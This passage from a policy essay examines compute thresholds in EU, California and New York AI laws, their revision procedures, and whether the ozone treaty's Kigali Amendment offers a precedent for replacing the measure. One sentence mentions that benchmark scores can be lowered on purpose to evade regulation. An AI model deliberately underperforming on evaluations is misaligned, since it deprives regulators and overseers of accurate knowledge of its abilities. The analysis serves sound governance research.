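The total is just under 10^24, about a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, as the EU's count is meant to, but this adds little because most of the compute went into training the teacher. California's definition covers the developer's own training run and later modifications, and does not mention a teacher's compute.

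New York's legislators saw this problem, and in an early version of the bill the State Senate defined a frontier model to include any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", however little compute the distillation needed. That would have covered even a tiny distilled model that only sorts emails, so the version that became law covered distilled models only if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The legislature dropped the distillation rule in March 2026 without replacing it.

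Erben and colleagues list synthetic data from other models among the developments that have weakened the link between compute and capability. The size of the effect is hard to establish because, as they also note, most leading companies keep their training methods secret. The small models in Epoch AI's comparison may owe their performance to distillation, better algorithms or both. The cause matters less to a regulator than the fact that these models are more capable than their training compute would indicate.

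### When capability is a poor guide to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. Erben and colleagues say the relationship between the two is poorly understood and changes over time. For example, a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix their software.

Some dangerous models need little compute to train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. When researchers changed it to favour the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.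 The laws in the EU, California and New York apply their thresholds only to models with a broad range of uses, so the thresholds would not apply to a specialised model like MegaSyn, however much compute it used.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says lawmakers should use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and combine it with other tools. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, and the tests should show that the model is harmless. The error would be far more serious if models above the threshold were banned.

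Regulators need a filter because they cannot examine every model. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it was about to gain new powers. More than 200 models had already been trained with more than 10^23 operations when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* was published. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

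The alternatives to training compute have serious faults as a first step. A benchmark score is available only after training, when a thief could already steal the model. Developers can raise scores by training on the test questions, or lower them on purpose to avoid regulation. Expert testers can examine a model more thoroughly, but two teams may disagree, and neither can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Compute is hard to reduce without losing capability, at least for a developer trying to build the world's best model.

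That last point is the strongest part of the defence. Erben and colleagues advise using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. New dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which any sensible threshold will include. Regulators can study the abilities there, and governments can prepare before smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's comparison suggests they have at most a year. Heim, who made the case for compute in 2024, is also an author of the 2025 study, so the two are not independent endorsements. In the later study, compute is still the best proxy available before a model's release, but the case for it is much more cautious.

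Regulators also need a way to deal with models the filter misses. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. But the Commission first has to notice the model, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to report it for having equivalent capabilities or impact. California has no such power of designation. Its legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

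### Who can revise the thresholds

The EU has the quickest procedure. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to supplement it with benchmarks and indicators. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself and that the European Parliament and the member governments can block but not rewrite. They normally have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. The Commission could therefore add a capability score without a new law, although removing compute from the article altogether would probably require one.

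The Commission has not used this power. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, mainly to address problems such as missing technical standards, but left Article 51 unchanged.

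In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend any updates, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Biden's executive order gave the US Secretary of Commerce a similar power until Trump revoked the order.

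New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the RAISE Act, including new reporting requirements. But the threshold is part of the law's definition of a frontier model, so a rule that changed it would invite a court challenge. The legislature can act quickly. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the amending bill to 6 January 2026 and the governor's signature to 27 March, 80 days later. That was an unusually easy case, however, because the governor had made agreement on the changes a condition of signing the original law.

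| Law | Who can change the number | Who can replace the measure | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | The Commission can add other measures; removing compute probably needs a new law | None |
| California | The legislature, with yearly advice | The legislature | None |
| New York | Probably only the legislature | The legislature | Same number; cost test and distillation rule removed |

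Except for distilled models, New York's original definition covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Removing this cost test changed the measure, since a model now qualifies solely by the number of operations used to train it. This change and the end of the distillation rule made New York's law depend more heavily on training compute.

### Moving the number or changing the unit

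Moving a training-compute threshold changes how many models a law covers, but no threshold can cover a more capable model while exempting a less capable one that took more compute to train. Suppose an older model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and a newer, more capable one took 5 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 covers only the older model, 10^26 covers neither, and 10^24 covers both.

There is also no agreement on whether to raise or lower the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing it twice a year and raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 now includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to monitor the most advanced models. If the purpose is to cover every model with a certain capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they reduce the compute needed to reach that capability. The EU's law partly supports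 the first purpose, because it targets capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

A proposed unit called effective compute would adjust for better algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, they improve 16-fold in three years, so 10^25 operations in 2026 would count as 1.6 × 10^26 at 2023 efficiency. This would correct comparisons between old and new models. But if all models from the same year get the same adjustment, the effect is the same as lowering the compute threshold every year. The unit would not distinguish a distilled model from an ordinary one of the same year and size, and it would ignore computation done when a model is used. Regulators would also have to agree on how to measure algorithmic progress.

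A capability score would be a more thorough change. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the same Commission series as Erben and colleagues' study, includes a proposal to combine results from several benchmarks into one score. A statistical method sets the weight of each benchmark, and the regulator chooses a reference model to fix the threshold. In the example above, the newer model would then rank above the older one, however little compute it took to train. The score would need regular updates. A model can now score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, one of the suggested benchmarks, for a fraction of a cent per question, so the benchmark may soon barely distinguish the leading models from cheap ones.

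The EU could use training compute to give early notice and a capability score to decide which models need continued scrutiny. Article 51 already allows for most of this. California would find it harder to adopt a score, because its Department of Technology must favour definitions that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them.

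## Whether the Kigali change is a sound precedent for AI rules

### The ozone treaty in AI proposals

Researchers who propose international bodies for AI have many possible models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation rules, the IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN and several arms control treaties. A few writers have used the ozone treaty, mostly as evidence that countries can agree to give up a dangerous technology.

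Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that one international body should have the sole right to train advanced models, with a worldwide ban on other training runs above 10^24 operations. They cite as a precedent the move under the Montreal Protocol from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". HFCs were safer for the ozone layer, but the parties had already agreed in 2016 to phase them down. The blogger alexbaxter1 suggests, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, a treaty modelled on the Protocol, with large computing clusters in place of CFC factories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and money for poorer countries, and warns that AI develops faster and involves more kinds of actors. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the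 Protocol among other treaties, but only to see how they end.

None of these writers uses Kigali's change of unit, and no other AI proposal seems to. The argument below is therefore new, and it draws on the treaty's history and on research into how to measure AI.

AI proposals include other ways to deal with compute becoming a less reliable measure of risk. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research into better algorithms, so that the same compute does not produce ever more capable models. An ozone treaty with a similar research restriction would have barred chemists from developing new gases. Kigali suggests a third option, keeping the regime but changing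 what it counts.

### The argument

The case for following Kigali rests on six premises, all of them at least roughly true of HFCs:

1. A regime can keep its institutions and replace its measure.
2. The new harm came from an activity that the regime already supervised.
3. Scientists had an accepted weight ready for the new harm.
4. Users had substitutes.
5. Negotiators could find new baselines that governments would accept.
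6. The harm grew slowly enough to wait for an agreement.

If all six also hold for AI, lawmakers can safely begin with training compute and change the measure when it stops tracking risk. If some do not, they have to decide more at the beginning.

### Keeping the institutions

Kigali supports the idea that a regime can continue after its measure is replaced, although delegates kept the old unit for the older gases and added a second one. The licences, yearly reports and Multilateral Fund all continued. The EU could legally do something similar for AI, since the Commission can add benchmarks to its compute threshold without a new law.

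The Kigali Amendment changed only the factor by which each tonne of gas is multiplied. Governments went on reporting tonnes, and customs officers who could measure shipments of HCFC-22 could learn to do the same for HFC-134a. Switching AI rules from compute to capability would replace the quantity being reported. A regulator cannot work out how well a model finds software flaws from a record of its training run, and needs people who can test the model. The Montreal Protocol was also 29 years old when Kigali was adopted in 2016, while the EU's duties for the most advanced models have applied only since August 2025. Supporters can fairly reply that the law in a young regime has fewer established practices to change, but regulators would still need people to do the testing.

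The second premise is somewhat stronger. The same industry made HFCs and the gases they replaced, and sold them to the same kinds of customers. In AI, some of the risk is moving from training to use, and both run on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that data centres report how customers use them. Cloud companies already record this use by the hour for billing, so a regulator that supervises large training runs could also supervise large-scale use.

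It would still miss a lot of smaller-scale use. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, is about as strict as any proposal, yet it leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Together those chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^10 operations per token, so even at a tenth of their peak speed the chips could produce

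(1.6 × 10^15) / (6 × 10^10) ≈ 26,000 tokens a second

or more than 2 billion a day. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A criminal group with a downloaded model could do a great deal of work on them without any data centre reporting it. Large-scale HFC production needs a chemical plant, which is much harder to overlook.

The two shifts also had different causes. The ozone treaty had pushed industry towards HFCs, so supporters of the amendment could argue that the parties were responsible for the result. AI companies began using more computation on each answer because this improved the answers, and compute thresholds had little influence on the change.

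### What could take the place of GWP

By 2016 governments had used GWPs in the climate treaties for years. A gas has the same GWP wherever someone releases it, and the weighted tonnes add up, so two shipments of 500 tonnes of HFC-134a cause as much warming as one of 1,000. Training compute does not add up this way. Ten training runs of 10^24 operations produce ten modest models, which together lack the abilities of one model trained with 10^25.

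The closest proposal to a GWP for AI is in Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier on the number of permits each developer needs. With a multiplier of 0.5, permits for 10^26 operations would cover a run of 2 × 10^26, and with a multiplier of 2 they would cover only 5 × 10^25. As under Kigali, a quantity is multiplied by a weight and counted against a shared cap. Christoph concedes, however, that compute is not itself harm. The multiplier would also depend on the developer's safeguards and the evaluators' judgement, and the evaluators would have to set it before the run had produced a model, or adjust the number of permits owed afterwards.

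Capability tests are closer to the harm, but their scores are less suited to weighting. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because one more point may reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. If so, regulators cannot weight models the way the treaty weights gases. It counts a tonne of HFC-23 as about ten tonnes of HFC-134a, and a comparable rule for AI would need a test that could establish that one model is as dangerous as ten others.

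This is a serious problem for a cap with tradable permits but a much smaller one for a threshold, because a law that covers every model at least as capable as a named reference model needs only a ranking of models by capability. The laws in the EU, California and New York all use thresholds, so Lewis's objection is a stronger argument against copying Kigali's cap than against changing the measure.

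The "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does look like a proper unit. It is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's largely software tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours might be 12 or 62. GWPs are also uncertain, but much less so.

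If part of this error affects all models by the same factor, a regulator can cancel that part by testing a reference model in the same way and setting the threshold at its result. A common error in the GWPs cancels similarly when a country's consumption is compared with its baseline. Errors that affect models differently would remain, for example if one developer had trained its model on tasks very similar to those in the test.

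AI tests also have to be replaced as models improve, whereas chemists don't have to measure HFC-32 again each time someone designs a better air conditioner. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than $1 million. The next generation of models may then need still longer tasks.

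Test results can also be hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. On this view, tests are better suited to deciding which models to exempt from further duties than which to ban.

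Regulators could instead count compute at the time of use, but the total would mostly reflect how many people use a model. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people uses 4 × 10^22 operations a day, and reaches the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight months. An attacker who has the same model write 10 billion tokens uses 2 × 10^21 operations, a twentieth of one day's ordinary traffic. A limit on compute per task would target such an attack better, but nobody could enforce it on a model that people run on their own machines.

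The remaining option is a list of triggers with no common scale. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would allow only an international laboratory to develop models beyond a "tolerable" level of risk, and would prohibit development beyond an "unacceptable" one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safeguards improve. Such triggers are based on what people are worried about, but somebody has to decide when a model has reached them. Finke finds the same difficulty with conditions for ending an AI agreement, because conditions that reflect the risk more accurately are usually harder to verify.

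Nothing available for AI does everything GWP did for HFCs. A reference model and a short list of triggers could be enough for a threshold law, but not for a cap like Kigali's, which has to add different things together.

### Substitutes and consent

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Refrigerator makers could switch to isobutane, but a government that gives up the most capable AI has no equivalent substitute. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that their proposed international body would develop safer designs, but they acknowledge that unsafe systems would have a competitive advantage and that there is little evidence yet that safer designs work.

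The objection is much stronger against a ban than against the laws now in force, which do not stop anyone from training a model. The alternative to an untested model is the same model after testing, which takes time and money but no new technology. Anyone who cites Kigali to support a ban on large training runs has to explain what countries would use instead.

The fifth premise, on baselines, doesn't apply to a threshold law, which sets the same number for everyone, but it matters for a cap. If each country's limit were a percentage of its past compute, the leading countries would keep their lead, and any country that expected such a rule would have a reason to build more data centres first. Developing countries had a similar incentive under Kigali, because their baseline years were still to come.

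Baseline years would be harder to agree on for AI because compute grows faster than HFC use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. If national totals grew at that rate, setting the baseline one year later would multiply a country's limit by four or five. At 10 per cent a year, HFC use would take 15 to 17 years to grow that much. A one-year difference over AI baselines would matter about as much as the gap between the baseline years in India's 2015 proposal and the North American one.

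Kigali's negotiators closed that gap with later deadlines, extra allowances and money. An AI agreement could also offer payments, and Christoph suggests that income from permit auctions could fund auditors and testing in poorer countries. But when technology improves quickly, later deadlines are more valuable to the countries that receive them and more dangerous to grant. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States, so giving China a deadline even one year later could let it overtake the United States.

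### Seven years of negotiation

Governments first proposed adding HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009 and agreed to do so in 2016. If HFC use grew by 10 to 15 per cent a year, it would have reached about 2 to 2.7 times its 2009 level by then. The delay was harmful, but the negotiators were still dealing with the same gases in 2016 and could still use the GWPs they had started with.

Kinniment and colleagues found that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, seven years would bring

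84 months / 3.6 ≈ 23 doublings

or an increase of about ten-million-fold. A horizon that began at 27 hours would end at more than 100,000 years of full-time work. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since no trend has to last for seven years and a task of that length means very little. But it does suggest that a measure chosen at the start of such a negotiation would be useless by the end.

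The doubling time seems fairly reliable. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's recalculation, which would give between 21 and 26 doublings. It is less certain how far it applies outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Task length also does not measure harm. Still, the comparison does not depend on the exact rate. If dangerous abilities doubled only once a year, they would still increase 128-fold in seven years.

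Supporters of the precedent could object that Kigali was a new amendment, and that regimes have faster methods for changing a number. The next table applies the 3.6-month doubling time to some of these methods.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Kigali, from first proposal to agreement | 7 years | about 10 million-fold |
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | at least 1 year | 10-fold |
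| EU delegated act, period for objections only | 3 to 6 months | 1.8- to 3.2-fold |
| New York's 2026 amending law | 80 days | 1.7-fold |
| Emergency change in If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty | immediate | none |

The amendment is therefore a poor model for keeping up with AI. The adjustment procedure is better, though probably still too slow in the form the ozone treaty uses. The sixth premise fails most clearly, and because it fails, an AI law needs from the day it takes effect a way to change its measure.

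### What transfers as drafting

Lawmakers can borrow from the treaty's text even where its history doesn't match the situation in AI. The Vienna Convention's reference to changes in climate gave supporters of HFC limits a legal argument. An AI law whose stated purpose covers harm from both training and using models would give a regulator similar room to act. Governments may distrust a purpose that commits them to too much. As a compromise, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) suggests a framework convention with a wide scope but specific obligations only on issues where states already agree.

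The ozone treaty also keeps its weights in annexes, separate from the duties that refer to them. The commentary on the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* supports the same approach. The draft includes compute thresholds in its text for clarity, but the commentary describes the numbers as guesses and says a real treaty would probably leave many such details out of the main text.

The most useful feature to copy is the ability to revise rules without ratification, and drafters could make revision faster. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical secretariat could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the executive council approved it. The Montreal Protocol requires much wider consent, which is one reason countries trusted it with binding limits. Requiring less consent speeds up changes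 but also binds more governments to rules they opposed.

Nobody has yet used the powers to revise the treaty's GWPs or the EU's compute threshold. Such powers are useful only if they are exercised, so an AI law should set dates for review. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty whose parties would review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler think a review might be needed every couple of months.

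Drafters should also decide how to treat anything the annex leaves out. The ozone treaty's default GWP of zero would leave a serious gap if it applied to an HFC. Its use of the highest value for HCFCs with an uncertain ODP is a better model for AI, because new kinds of models and new ways of using them will keep appearing. The draft treaty goes further by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence.

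Kigali kept the ozone-depletion unit alongside the new CO2-equivalent one. An AI law could likewise keep its compute threshold for early warning when it adds a capability score. Regulators could also use the unbroken compute record to track how the relationship between compute and capability changes.

### One clause, drafted two ways

Consider a law with a single operative sentence: "The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations shall carry out full safety tests and report the results." The legislature alone can change it. A second law has the same aim but uses the treaty's features:

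1. The purpose of this law is to prevent serious harm from the training or use of general-purpose AI models.
2. The provider of a model that reaches any limit in the annex shall carry out full safety tests and report the results.
3. The regulator may change the annex on 60 days' notice and shall review it every six months.
4. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations counts as over the limit until its provider submits a score on the annex's hacking tasks.

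One limit in the annex is 10^25 training operations, and the other is a score of 50 per cent on a set of hacking tasks, with up to 10^15 operations for each task. The regulator chose 50 per cent because an existing model, A, had reached that score and experts considered A dangerous enough to need full tests. A took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so both laws cover it.

Two years later another company releases model B, which has 30 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. With 10^15 operations per task, B can write about 17,000 tokens and solves 20 per cent of the tasks. But users have begun to let models work for much longer. With 10^17 operations per task, B can write about 1.7 million tokens, which lets it check its work and start again, and it solves 60 per cent of the tasks.

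Under the first law, B is below the threshold, so its provider has no duty to test it or to tell anyone how it performs. If outside researchers warn about B, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a new law.

Under the second law, the provider must submit a score because B took more than 10^23 operations to train. The score is 20 per cent, so B avoids the full tests at first. At the next six-monthly review, the regulator sees how people now use such models and raises the allowance to 10^17 operations per task. Sixty days later, B's score is 60 per cent and its provider must carry out the full tests. If the provider complains that the law was only about training, the regulator can point to the law's stated purpose. The compute limit still applies to the next very large training run, before anyone can test the resulting model.

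The regulator has to keep the limit at the level of ability that first caused concern, even though the ozone treaty's example could suggest moving it. If the regulator also retested A with the larger allowance, found that A now solved 85 per cent, and raised the limit to match, B would escape the limit again. When scientists revise a GWP, it makes sense for consumption and the baseline to move together because the gas itself has not changed. But when people let a model work for longer, it can actually do more.

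The second law takes more work to run, because each of the 200 or more models above 10^23 operations would need a score. It also has little control over models after release. If B's provider has published the model for anyone to download, new duties will not remove the copies people already have. An attacker could also use far more computation than the test allows. At a tenth of their peak speed, the 16 unmonitored chips could run 10^19 operations against a single target in under two hours.

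### Doing without a single number

The treaty uses two units and a separate rule for HFC-23, and it still does not account for the TFA that HFOs produce. AI may cause harms as different as hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, so a single score for AI is likely to miss more.

Combining the harms into one score can also hide the worst cases. Suppose a regulator averages a model's scores in hacking and biology and sets the limit at 60. A model that scores 90 in hacking and 10 in biology averages 50 and is not covered, while one that scores 65 in both is. Separate limits of 80 would cover the first model and leave out the second, which is presumably what the regulator wants, since being weak in biology does not make a model that is good at hacking any safer.

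If Anyone Builds It defends numerical limits on the ground that they prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cites the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Several separate numbers keep most of that advantage, but they produce more false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, the five together flag

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 per cent

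That is tolerable if a flag leads only to closer examination, and much less so if it leads to a ban.

Some critics would drop numerical thresholds for models and regulate what people do with AI instead. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2025), both approaches face serious objections, and rules on uses can be just as burdensome as rules on models. Rules on uses would also come too late for a model that someone has already stolen or published. Scholefield and colleagues prefer to keep a compute threshold for selecting models, and then require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. Adding audits gives up the simplicity that made Kigali's cap easy to administer. But Kigali needed a common unit so that countries could exchange one gas for another under a shared limit, and a law used only to select models for examination doesn't need one.
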